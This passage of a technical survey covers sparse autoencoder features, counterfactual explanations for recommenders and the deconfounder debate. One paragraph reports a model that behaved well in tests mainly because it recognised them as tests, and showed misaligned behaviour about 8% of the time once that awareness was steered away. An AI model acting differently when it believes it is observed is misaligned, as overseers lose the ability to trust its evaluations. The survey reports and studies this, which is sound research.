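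In a good autoencoder, all 22 true features passed the 0.90 threshold for a match, but two of their partners had no effect when ablated, because they were never active when the true feature was present. In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, 17 of the 22 partners had no effect. Bal's abstract describes these 17 as 77% of the features that passed the threshold, but only one of them had passed it. In a second run with stricter control of randomness, 18 of the 22 passed in the degraded autoencoder, and three of those 18 had no effect. In the good autoencoder, it was again two of 22. The share of well-matched features with no effect in that run was therefore 9% in the good autoencoder and 17% in the degraded one. These figures come from one toy network and one random seed.

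The inert matches all had similarities above 0.98 in the second run, so they were not borderline cases. The toy network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, d and −d, to save space. The autoencoder learned one feature with direction d, which matched both members of the pair because the comparison ignored the sign. But its encoder lets through only positive values, so the learned feature was active for one member and never for the other. Keeping the sign in the comparison would have exposed the problem without any intervention.

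Steering gave the opposite result for the same pairs. When Bal pushed the two inert features of the good autoencoder in the negative direction, the output for the neglected true feature rose by 203 and 310 times the average change in the other outputs. These features would be useless for monitoring but effective for steering, so features need to be tested separately for each use.

Bal also ran a small test on GPT-2, using eight prompts about each of 83 concepts and eight prompts without it. Each concept's direction was the difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts, and the threshold for a match was only 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and for one of them the matched feature was never active when the concept was present. One case in seven shows that the problem can occur in a real model but gives almost no idea how often it does. The matching was also crude, since a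 single learned feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

A feature that affects a model's output may not affect it the same way in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and compared the changes in the model's scores for the next word. Few features pushed these scores in one consistent direction. This makes sense for a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word, since that word differs from prompt to prompt. Features tied to facts, such as the country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but these still usually spread over several directions. A feature can therefore have a clear description and a real effect but still be unreliable for steering the model.

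### Whether repeated training finds the same features

If a feature belongs to the model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random starting weights. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features, counting a feature as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The figure was 42% for smaller autoencoders on Pythia 160M, and even across nine runs about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Many of the unshared features had accurate descriptions, so a feature that is easy to describe may still be missing from the next run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of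 what the model uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues report more favourable results. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if its decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 with one from that run. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did.

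The unstable features also mattered less to GPT-2's next-word predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into the model. Deleting stable features damaged the predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because the unstable ones are active less often. Although the unstable features differed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the activation space. This resembles the film ratings that fitted two different pairs of tastes, where the data determined the space but not the axes within it.

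The share of features that recur across training runs depends heavily on the settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders per setting on the small model Pythia-70m. About 64% of features recurred in all three runs when 64 could be active at once, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. With 256, nearly four fifths of the features were almost never active, but only about 16% of the rest recurred in all three runs. All the runs received the text in the same order, which probably increased their agreement.

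Two sparse autoencoders can learn the same directions and still activate different features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some sets of directions, this can happen even when the two encoders are equally accurate and equally sparse. With the three directions from the earlier example, the activation (1.6, 0.8) equals both 1.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ and d₁ + d₃. Both sums are exact and use two features, so feature 3 could be active in one autoencoder and inactive in the other.

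Nelson and colleagues developed a variant that gives more consistent results, partly by letting a feature's activity be negative. They treat consistency between runs as a minimum requirement, because features that change from run to run can't all be the true ones. But consistency is not evidence that a feature has an effect. In both of Bal's autoencoders, the same two opposite pairs produced matches that had no effect.

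### How much evidence a claim needs

Researchers disagree about how much these problems matter. Joshi and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should go no further than the evidence for them. On their view, a low reconstruction error shows that the autoencoder has found one sparse description of the activations, a good description of a feature shows when it is active, and ablating the feature shows its effect on the prompts tested. Saying that a feature "encodes" honesty can imply much more, such as that the model's computation depends on this feature and that no other would serve as well.

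Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 papers to see how common such wording is. About 54% could be read as stronger than the evidence, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. Seven models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately. The exercise measured wording, and the researchers stress that it does not show the findings to be unreliable.

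Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why its interpretability team gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks and now measures progress on concrete test tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It found them good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for it.

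Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did no better. The researchers got this result while understanding only part of what was happening inside the model.

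Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to other situations. When several internal explanations would produce the same success, whether it carries over depends on which one is right. They cite classifiers that were built on autoencoder features and failed on data unlike their training data. Google DeepMind reports the same disappointing result, and its team responded by putting less effort into autoencoders, whereas Joshi and colleagues want to establish the conditions under which autoencoder features would be identifiable.

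The Sonnet audit gives some support to each side. Steering exposed behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed, and that usefulness is reason enough to choose the method. But the 8% estimates how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test only if the vector changed that suspicion and nothing else that affects its behaviour. The same requirement applied to setting the barometer's needle. Google DeepMind itself calls ruling out side effects of steering a core difficulty.

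### Causes that stop at the model

Intervening inside a trained model is also easy, because researchers can record every activation and set any of them to any value. Guo and colleagues could therefore run the Turkish prompt with and without a feature and see both results.

Some difficulties remain even with complete access to the model. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts often make up for it, which Google DeepMind calls self-repair. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't prove that the part was unused. A large edit can also push the activations into a range that ordinary text never produces. Researchers must also choose which variables to intervene on, so the instability of autoencoder features affects even a perfectly executed experiment.

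As with the rent and the anomaly score, these experiments identify causes of the model's output. Ablating a feature made "Turkish" more likely as the next word, but that result is not evidence about which languages people in Turkey speak.

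## Experiments on why an item was recommended

When someone asks why a streaming service recommended a film, the service can run the same kind of test on its own system by changing part of the input and checking whether the output changes. Many such services use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the recorded behaviour of many users. Matrix factorisation is a classic method for this, and it needs no description of the films.

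### A small table of ratings

Suppose three users have rated four films from 1 to 5, and Cleo hasn't seen *The Chase*:

| | *The Heist* | *The Chase* | *The Wedding* | *The Trial* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cleo | 3 | ? | 3 | 3 |

Here matrix factorisation gives each user and each film a list of two numbers, and the predicted rating is the dot product of the user's list and the film's list. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the known ratings as closely as possible.

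One solution fits this table exactly. The users are Ana (2, 1), Ben (1, 2) and Cleo (1.5, 1.5), and the films are *The Heist* (2, 0), *The Chase* (2, 1), *The Wedding* (0, 2) and *The Trial* (1, 1). Ana's rating of *The Heist* is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4. Cleo's missing rating of *The Chase* is 1.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 4.5, so the service recommends the film to her.

The first number is high for *The Heist* and *The Chase* and zero for *The Wedding*, so an analyst might name it "thrillers" and conclude that Ana likes thrillers twice as much as Ben does. But we can replace each user's numbers (a, b) with (a + b, b) and each film's numbers (c, d) with (c, d − c) without changing any prediction, because (a + b)c + b(d − c) = ac + bd. The films' first numbers stay the same, so the name "thrillers" fits as well as before. The users' numbers become (3, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 1.5), so the analyst would now conclude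 that all three like thrillers equally.

Any invertible transformation of the users' numbers works the same way if the films' numbers undergo the matching inverse. This generalizes the ambiguity that rotation caused for the tastes for action and romance. The ratings determine the prediction of 4.5, but "Ana likes thrillers more than Ben" is an interpretation of just one of many equally good solutions.

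Similarities between films can be just as arbitrary. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For *The Heist* and *The Trial* it is 0.71. Multiplying every film's first number by 10 and dividing every user's first number by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the similarity to 0.995. The opposite scaling lowers it to 0.10. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) derives this result for linear matrix factorisation models.

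*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training is at fault, not the measure, and proves that the ambiguity disappears if training forces every list to have length 1. This constraint rules out rescaling but still allows all the lists to be rotated together, which preserves lengths and angles but changes the individual numbers. The similarities are therefore stable, but what each factor should be called is still undetermined.

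*From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that is easier to interpret. Each factor is a "user type" with its own rating for every film, within the normal range, and each user is a mixture of types with weights that add up to 1. In the small table, Ana and Ben could be the two types, with Cleo an equal mixture of both. These limits exclude many alternatives, but not all. For example, the second type could instead rate the four films 1.5, 3.75, 4.5 and 3. The predictions would be unchanged, but Cleo would be 60% Ana's type instead of 50%.

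### Three answers to "why this film?"

A service that recommends a film might tell the user that people with similar tastes liked it, that it resembles others the user has watched, or that the service would have recommended something else if the user had not watched films A and B.

The answer about similar people can be true without identifying a cause of the output. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Amazon data, in which its recommender suggested a baby stroller. One available explanation was that the user had rated a men's hair paste highly, and somebody else who liked the hair paste also liked the stroller. That link exists in the data, but deleting the user's rating of the hair paste left the stroller at the top of the list. Deleting the user's rating of a nursery storage basket was enough to replace the stroller with a video-streaming device.

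An explanation based on resemblance has the same weakness, and the similarity may be an artifact of scaling. Manderlier and colleagues also call explanations based on viewing history unfaithful to their model, because the model calculates scores from user types and not directly from the films watched. However, the history helped determine the user's mixture of types, so someone could test whether part of it mattered by deleting that part and recalculating.

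Only the answer about films A and B reports such a test. It is a counterfactual explanation that identifies a cause of the output. It also avoids the ambiguity of the factors because it relies on predictions, which stay the same when the coordinates change. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) advises analysts to rely on quantities with this property.

### Searching for the smallest set

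Suppose a user has watched films A, B, C and D, and the service recommends film R, with film S in second place. In this simple recommender, each watched film adds points to each candidate:

| Film watched | Points for R | Points for S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Total | 16 | 10 | 6 |

The search then goes as follows:

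1. Choose a possible replacement, here S, and calculate its distance from first place, which is 6 points.
2. Calculate how much each watched film contributes to that gap, and sort the films by this amount: A, B, C, D.
3. Remove A and rescore. R has 11 points and S has 9, so R stays first.
4. Remove B as well. R has 7 points and S has 8, so S takes first place.
5. Repeat for other replacements and keep the smallest set found.

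Removing films A and B together would have changed the recommendation from R to S, but removing any single film or any other pair would not. The explanation is therefore "we would have recommended S if you had not watched A and B". Film C contributes most to R's score, but it adds almost as much to S's. A search that removed films in order of their contribution to R alone would have started with C and would have had to remove C, A and B to change the recommendation.

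Sorting always finds a smallest set here because the points add up. In general, the only sure method is to try every subset, and a user with 20 films has more than a million. Ghazimatin and colleagues proved that their method finds a smallest set quickly for one family of recommenders, which is based on random walks through a network of users, items and reviews. When the replacement came from the original top five, the average set contained 3.4 actions on Amazon data and 1.7 on data from the book site Goodreads.

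### Retraining or only rescoring

The example removed films from the user's input without changing the recommender. This is rescoring, and it supports the claim that the current trained model would put S first given a history without A and B.

But the user's history was also part of the training data. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) therefore requires deleting the removed films from the training data too and retraining the model. The explanation then means that the whole procedure, including training, would have produced a different recommendation. This is closer to what people probably understand by "if you had not watched A and B". Basic matrix factorisation always requires some refitting, because Cleo's two numbers come from training and there is no separate input to edit.

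Training a large model again for every candidate set would take far too long. Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, estimate the result with influence functions. If θ stands for the model's parameters, n for the number of training records and L(z, θ) for the error on record z, removing z changes the parameters by approximately

(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

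The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which record z shifted the parameters, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average error, measures how strongly the other records limit that shift. ACCENT uses this estimate to calculate each film's effect on the gap between two candidates, then searches as in the example. One of its explanations is that the system recommended *The Godfather II* to a user because of *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather*, and would otherwise have recommended *Apt Pupil*.

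Tran and colleagues then checked the estimates by retraining the recommenders for 452 users from a public set of film ratings. With one neural recommender, the predicted replacement took the original recommendation's place in 82% of cases, and the average explanation contained 2.8 films. With another, it did so in only 57% of cases, and the average was 4.7 films. One cause of the failures was the assumption that removing a record affects only the numbers for that user and that film. The estimates also sometimes exaggerated the combined effect of several films, so the search stopped too early. A follow-up, *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022), also warns that this kind of search can give smaller sets but more errors.

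### How short an explanation can be

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared eleven explanation methods in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, rescoring the films without retraining any model. A method succeeded if the recommended film left the top of the list altogether. For matrix factorisation on a million film ratings, ACCENT removed one film on average from the user's history and pushed the recommended film out of the top three in 18% of cases. LXR, which trains a separate network to pick out important films, succeeded in 81% of cases but removed about 11 films. ACCENT stops once another film overtakes the recommended one, which may be why the recommended film so often stayed in the top three.

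Some methods for recommenders built on networks of users and films made far more changes. On the same data, one displaced its target item 98% of the time by making about 222,000 changes to a network with 575,128 recorded interactions. This shows that the changes are enough to displace the item, but nobody could use them as an explanation.

The trade-off is even clearer in recommendations for groups. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (Stratigi, Bikakis and Stefanidis, 2026) considers families or friends who choose a film together. Its searches remove films from the members' histories, rerun the group recommender and check whether the target film has left the top ten. For groups of five on film data, the fastest search ran the recommender 134 times and returned 134 films on average. A second search started in the same way, then tried putting each film back, and returned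 2.9 films after 265 runs. Nearly all the films in the first explanation had therefore been unnecessary.

The shortest sets averaged 1.3 films but tended to contain lesser-known films. Stratigi and colleagues also measured how evenly an explanation draws on the members' histories, since a member may object if it names only their films. They tested one type of recommender on simulated groups and did not ask people what they thought of the explanations.

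### Likely changes and comparisons between items

A small change to a user's history can produce a history that few real users would have. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (Černý, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who gave *Pulp Fiction* four stars and asks why the service suggests *Kill Bill*. The explanation "You would not have got it if you had given *Pulp Fiction* three stars" describes a plausible user. The same statement with one star may be just as true, but few people with that user's other ratings would rate the film so low. The paper's method adds a statistical model of users' histories and looks for a small change that also results in a likely history.

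They also compared two definitions of success. One requires the item to fall below a certain position in the ranking, while the other, which is easier to calculate, only requires its score to fall below a threshold. On public data, about 30% of the explanations that met the score requirement left the item among the top recommendations, because the same change had also lowered other items' scores.

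Other methods change the item instead of the user's history. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains a recommendation by finding the smallest reduction in the item's qualities that would remove it from the list. *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations* (Yu, 2025) criticizes this approach with an example about headphones. A user weights battery life at 4, comfort at 5 and price at 3. Headphone A scores 4.5, 3 and 3, for a weighted total of 18 + 15 + 9 = 42, and headphone B totals 40. Lowering A's comfort score from 3 to 2.5 reduces its total to 39.5, below B's, so the method gives comfort as the reason for recommending A, even though A is less comfortable than B.

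Yu's method swaps the two products' scores on one quality at a time. Swapping the price scores puts B ahead, but swapping comfort or battery life doesn't, so A beat B on price. The older explanation, which Yu calls inaccurate, is correct about what would happen if A were less comfortable. The swap shows what gives A its advantage over B, which a shopper is more likely to want to know.

On three sets of Amazon reviews, the qualities Yu's method selected were necessary for the recommendation in 73% to 77% of cases, compared with 50% to 53% for the method of Tan and colleagues. Only about 9% of the selected qualities matched the reference explanations taken from reviews. A quality can therefore affect the model's recommendation even if customers don't mention it.

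### Turning removals into prose

*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to summarise long lists of films, which are hard to read. Seven methods produced the lists by finding films whose removal from a user's history would push the top recommendation out of the top five. The average list length ranged from 10 films, for ACCENT, to 21. ACCENT succeeded 99% of the time, far more often than in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, which used the same collection of film ratings. This study used a different recommender and allowed up to 50 removals, so success rates from different studies are hard to compare.

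The language model received the genres and years of up to 20 removed films and up to 20 others from the same user's history. It then wrote a phrase such as "comedy and drama films from 1990s". Classifiers trained on human judgements estimated how many films in each group fitted the phrase. That example fitted 53% of the removed films and 45% of the others, so it hardly distinguished them. "Drama films from 1960s to 1990s" did better, fitting 50% of the removed films and 10% of the others. "Comedy films from 1980s and 1990s" fitted the wrong group better, with 25% of the removed films and 45% of the others. Further training of the language models usually helped, but even with the best combination of methods, the average difference between the groups was only 22 percentage points.

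Cahlik and colleagues conclude that the summaries keep their causal grounding, which seems too generous. In the test, removing particular films changed the recommendation, but the summary sentence refers to a whole category, and nobody removed that category and ran the recommender again. Doing so would be easy and would test the sentence's claim.

### What persuades and what is faithful

Services explain recommendations for reasons including trust, sales and, in some cases, legal duties. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) notes that most research has measured whether explanations are persuasive, clear or satisfying, and that few studies test whether they match the model's actual process. *FIRE* (2025) adds that fluent explanations written like customer reviews often contain generic praise that has little to do with why the model chose the item.

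User studies have mostly measured people's impressions of explanations. Ghazimatin and colleagues showed 500 crowd workers two kinds of explanation, and 70% found those based on the user's own actions more useful than those that linked the user to the product through other people and items. In a second study, workers rated the usefulness of 200 explanations of each kind on a scale from 1 to 3. Those based on the user's actions averaged 1.91 and the others 1.78. The workers had to imagine being the customer, so they could judge whether an explanation sounded sensible but not whether it was true.

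Manderlier and colleagues asked 326 people to rate film recommendations and the explanations a language model had written for them. Some explanations used the recommender's user types, and others used only the person's favourite films, which the researchers consider unfaithful to the recommender. People liked all the kinds of explanation, with moderate differences between them. Even for the explanations based on user types, the researchers instructed the language model to leave out the types' weights and to spark the reader's curiosity.

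Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of film recommendations in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*. Their recommender recorded the path that led it to each film, such as a genre shared with a film the user had watched. A language model then wrote explanations from 18 prompts, some of which left out the path. Neither the 216 people nor the 14 language models that rated the explanations could reliably detect content that wasn't factual. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend checking accuracy separately, because a highly rated explanation can still be inaccurate.

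Černý and colleagues asked 20 bank customers to rate explanations of shops recommended from their own card payments. The explanations came from five versions of the method, and each version averaged above 4 out of 6. The highest-rated version used the score threshold, which doesn't guarantee that the shop would drop down the list, and ignored how likely the changed history was. It also gave the shortest explanations, with about three shops each. A slower version that guaranteed the drop and considered likelihood scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study gives no sign that customers notice when an explanation lacks the guarantee, though with 20 people it could have missed a real difference.

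*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that explanations built on principles of persuasion change what people choose, most strongly when the item already suits them. It also cites findings that some people feel more trust just from knowing that explanations are available, without reading them. A service that picks explanations by their effect on clicks or trust would therefore have little reason to prefer those that accurately describe why it recommended an item.

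### What a tested explanation leaves out

Even a faithful explanation does not explain the user's history. It can establish that R is on the list because of A and B, but not why the user watched A. A friend may have chosen it, or the service may have put it at the top of the screen, in which case an earlier recommendation helped to cause this one.

Deleting a record is also different from not having watched the film, just as changing the rent on a claim form is different from moving house. Someone who skipped film A would probably have watched something else that evening, and that would have entered their history instead and might have led to different suggestions.

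The explanation also doesn't show whether the recommendation will change what the user does. Someone who loved A and B might have looked for R anyway. To find out, the service would have to compare what people watch when it recommends R with what they watch when it doesn't, either by running a randomised experiment or by estimating the effect from its records.

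## Estimating causes from recommendation records

A service that wants to know how people would react to a film can ask some of them to watch it, or try to estimate this from the ratings it already has. The existing ratings cost nothing extra, but they come from people who chose the film or saw it because the service recommended it.

Suppose 200 of a service's 1,000 users are horror fans. If everyone watched a certain horror film, the fans would give it 4.5 stars on average and the other 800 users 2.5. But only 60% of the fans (120 people) and 5% of the others (40 people) watch it. The average recorded rating is (120 × 4.5 + 40 × 2.5)/160 = 4.0. If the service showed the film to everyone, the average would be 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.9.

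A taste for horror is a confounder because it affects both whether a user sees the film (the exposure) and how they rate it. If the service had recorded who the fans were, it could weight fans and non-fans by their shares of all users, as in the job-training example. But no service has a complete list of confounders. *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a listener's mood, which can affect song ratings but is missing from the data.

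Matrix factorisation estimates each user's tastes, so it can partly tell fans from other users. But it normally fits only the recorded ratings, as if people had picked films at random. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) describes a user who mostly watches westerns but has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. An ordinary recommender gives the dramas little weight because there are only two. But she had few chances to see any, so liking both suggests a stronger preference than the count does.

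### A substitute for the missing confounder

The deconfounder is the most direct attempt to get causal estimates from an unsupervised model. Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, start from the observation that a confounder which affects many exposures leaves a pattern in them. Horror fans watch many of the same films, so their shared taste shows up in the viewing records even if nobody measured it. For recommendations, the method works as follows:

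1. Set a_ui to 1 if user u has rated film i, and to 0 otherwise. Fit a factor model to this table, without using the ratings themselves. Wang and colleagues use Poisson factorisation, which gives each user a list of non-negative numbers π_u and each film a list λ_i, and treats a_ui as a random count with mean π_uᵀλ_i.
2. Check the model by hiding some exposures and testing how well it predicts them.
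3. Calculate the reconstruction â_ui, which is the value of π_uᵀλ_i that the model expects given all the exposures. It is high for films that fit the user's viewing pattern, whether or not the user has seen them. This is the substitute for the unmeasured confounder.
4. Fit the ratings with y_ui(a) = a · θ_uᵀβ_i + γ_u â_ui + noise, where a is 1 if the user watches the film. The lists θ_u and β_i are those of ordinary matrix factorisation, and γ_u measures how strongly the substitute affects this user's ratings.
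5. Predict y_ui(1) for every unseen film and recommend the highest.

If γ_u is 1, a rating of 4 leaves 3.2 for the user's taste to explain when the film's reconstruction is 0.8, and 3.9 when it is 0.1. The two Korean dramas therefore count for more than two typical westerns with the same ratings.

Wang and Blei justify the substitute by contradiction. If exposures to different films are independent among users with the same substitute value, no remaining variable can affect several exposures, because it would make them dependent. A variable that affects only one exposure would not create this dependence, so the method assumes that the analyst has measured every confounder of this kind. It also assumes that what one user watches does not affect another's ratings, and that every set of exposures remains possible at each value of the substitute (overlap). For the recommender, the proof also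 assumes that the number of films grows without limit.

### Results on randomly chosen items

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two data sets that contain ratings of both items users chose and items picked at random. In Yahoo! R3, 15,400 users gave over 300,000 ratings to songs they had chosen, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs. In the Coat data, each of 290 people rated 24 coats of their own choice and 16 random ones. The researchers trained the models on the ratings of chosen items and tested them on the ratings of random items.

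They compared three ordinary rating models with their deconfounded versions. They also tried inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to ratings that were unlikely to be in the records. The table shows the mean squared error for users who were already in the training data:

| Rating model | Yahoo!, ordinary | Yahoo!, weighting | Yahoo!, deconfounded | Coat, ordinary | Coat, weighting | Coat, deconfounded |
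|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 1.963 | 1.893 | 1.768 | 1.422 | 1.358 | 1.341 |
| Poisson | 1.539 | 1.513 | 1.447 | 1.657 | 1.631 | 1.657 |
| Weighted | 2.047 | 1.845 | 1.658 | 1.658 | 1.612 | 1.569 |

The probabilistic model's typical error on the Yahoo! data fell from about 1.40 to 1.33 rating points. The paper reports an improvement on every measure, but in its own figures the Poisson model's error on the Coat data did not change, and the probabilistic model's error for new users in that data rose from 1.490 to 1.540.

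The test items were selected at random, so exposure to them did not depend on taste. These gains are therefore good evidence that the method predicts reactions to unfamiliar items better. They are weaker evidence that it does so by removing confounding, because people's choices also reveal their tastes, and the reconstruction could improve predictions just by adding information about each user. Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Causal Reasoning for Recommendations* that recommendations first improved and then got worse as confounding increased. They explain this by saying that confounders shared by many items also carry useful information about users.

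### Objections to the theory

Several statisticians soon challenged the claim that the deconfounder identifies causal effects. D'Amour argues in *Comment* (2019) that the same exposures can't serve both as measurements of the confounder and as the treatments whose effects the analyst wants to know.

Suppose half of a service's users are horror fans. Among users with a certain viewing history, 80% are fans and 60% renew their subscriptions. Even if a factor model gets the 80% exactly right, the records don't show how many of those who renew are fans. If all of them are, then 75% of the fans with this history renew and none of the others do. Giving everyone this history would then lead to a renewal rate of 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 0% = 37.5%. But if half of the fans and all of the others renew, which also fits the records, the rate would be 75%.

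A more informative history would not solve the problem. If only fans had this history, the records would not show how other users react to it, and the rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. In *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, D'Amour (2019) proves that, in general, the data don't determine the effect of setting the exposures, even with a unique factor model, unless there is no confounding to correct or the analyst restricts how the outcome depends on the exposures and the confounder. Assuming linear effects, for example, may produce a single answer, but the data can't test the part of the assumption that selects that answer.

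Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, reach a similar conclusion from how the method calculates its substitute. The substitute is a function of the exposures, so each set of exposures comes with only one value of it, but the adjustment formula needs outcomes for the same exposures at other values. They also point out that the method fails if one cause affects another. In their example, casting Sean Connery as James Bond may influence the choice of Bernard Lee as M. Viewing records have the same problem whenever someone watches a sequel because they saw the original.

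In *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) wrote that the paper had "foundational errors". They argue that a variable can make the exposures independent of one another without making them independent of how people would react. Ogburn and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, give a small numerical example, restated here with films. Two films each reach half of the users, independently of each other. Half of the users are easily pleased and would rate any film highly, and they happen to be exactly the users who have seen one of the two films but not both. A factor model finds no pattern in the exposures because they are independent, and neither exposure by itself is associated with being easily pleased. Yet everyone who saw exactly one film gives high ratings, even though changing what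 people see would not change anyone's ratings.

### Replies and concessions

In a reply also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2019) deny that there are foundational errors. They stress that their theorems require the exposures to "pinpoint" the substitute, or determine it exactly. This can happen when the number of exposures grows without limit while the substitute stays a fixed size. They accept that unmeasured single-cause confounders would invalidate the estimates and that the correction increases variance. They also advise against using the method when the causes affect one another.

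In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, Wang and Blei (2020) adopted a stricter assumption suggested by Imai and Jiang. It requires that, given some variable shared by several causes, all the causes taken together are independent of how people would react. This rules out the example of the easily pleased users. They acknowledge in a footnote that one of the counterexamples did satisfy the original definition. They also write that the deconfounder is "not a turnkey solution" and that researchers should still try to measure confounders.

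Ogburn and colleagues then agreed that the new assumptions are enough for a factor model to control for confounding, though they called this unsurprising. They still reject the theorems about causal effects because, if the exposures determine the substitute, the formulas refer to impossible cases, like asking for the average outcome when A = 1 and A² = 10. Wang and Blei accept that overlap fails for the full set of causes, but say their theorems rely on further technical assumptions to deal with this.

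A narrower claim, about the effect of only one film, has fared better. The analyst uses a user's exposure to all the other films to measure taste, so each exposure serves either as the cause under study or as a measure of taste. Wang and colleagues rely on this version for their recommender, and *Multiple Causes* (2019) develops the idea of using some causes as proxies when estimating the effects of others. D'Amour considers this more promising than the general method, but notes that the other exposures must reveal the confounder completely. Overlap must also hold, so some fans must miss the film and some non-fans must see it. An analyst can partly check these conditions by testing whether the exposures are independent given the substitute, but such tests are notoriously difficult.

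### Whether the factor model adds anything

Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020) prove in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* that, under the deconfounder's assumptions, a sufficiently flexible regression of the outcome on all the exposures converges, as the number of exposures grows, to the same answer as the deconfounder. The method may therefore not need a factor model. The substitute is calculated from the exposures, so it adds no information to them.

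Their linear model shows why many exposures help. Suppose one confounder raises each of m exposures by θ and the outcome by γ, and the exposures also contain independent noise with variance σ². With unlimited records, ordinary regression overstates the effect of each exposure by

θγ / (mθ² + σ²).

If θ, γ and σ² are all 1, the error is 0.5 with one exposure, 0.1 with nine and 0.01 with 99. More exposures provide more information about the confounder, so the regression increasingly adjusts for it without a separate factor model. But a confounder that affects only nine exposures still causes an error of 0.1 in each of their effects, even if the data include a million other exposures. The assumption of no single-cause confounders therefore seems too weak, because a confounder shared by just a few exposures also causes bias.

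Grimmer and colleagues also repeated six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers and found that neither the deconfounder nor ordinary regression was consistently better. In a simulated medical study with two treatments, the deconfounder's root mean squared error for one effect was 0.690, compared with 0.125 for ordinary regression, mostly because its estimates varied more between samples. In another of their simulations, the predictive check on the factor model, which was meant to make the method checkable, did not reliably indicate when the causal estimates were good.

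Wang and Blei's main example with real data estimated how much each of 901 actors contributed to the revenue of 2,828 films. When Grimmer and colleagues reproduced it, the largest effect belonged to Stan Lee, the comics writer whose cameos in Marvel films total about 200 seconds. The deconfounder estimated that his appearance multiplied a film's revenue by 9.29, adding $15.5 billion in all. Ordinary regression gave almost the same figure, 9.31. When Grimmer and colleagues fitted the factor model again, Courteney Cox came first with a multiplier of 15.32, so the ranking depended on the particular fit.

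Adjusting for the films' budgets gave much more reasonable estimates. A large budget attracts many well-known actors and raises revenue, so it is the kind of confounder that the factor model should have captured. Grimmer and colleagues conclude that neither method is ready for practical use. They did not repeat the recommender tests, so the gains in those tests are still evidence about prediction.

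### Later methods for recommenders

Zhu and colleagues replace Poisson factorisation with a neural network that can capture more complex viewing patterns. They still assume that no confounder affects only one item, on the grounds that modern catalogues are large. Very few users share the same set of exposures, which leads to high variance. Adding user features such as age and location reduces this variance but doesn't make the assumption about confounders easier to check.

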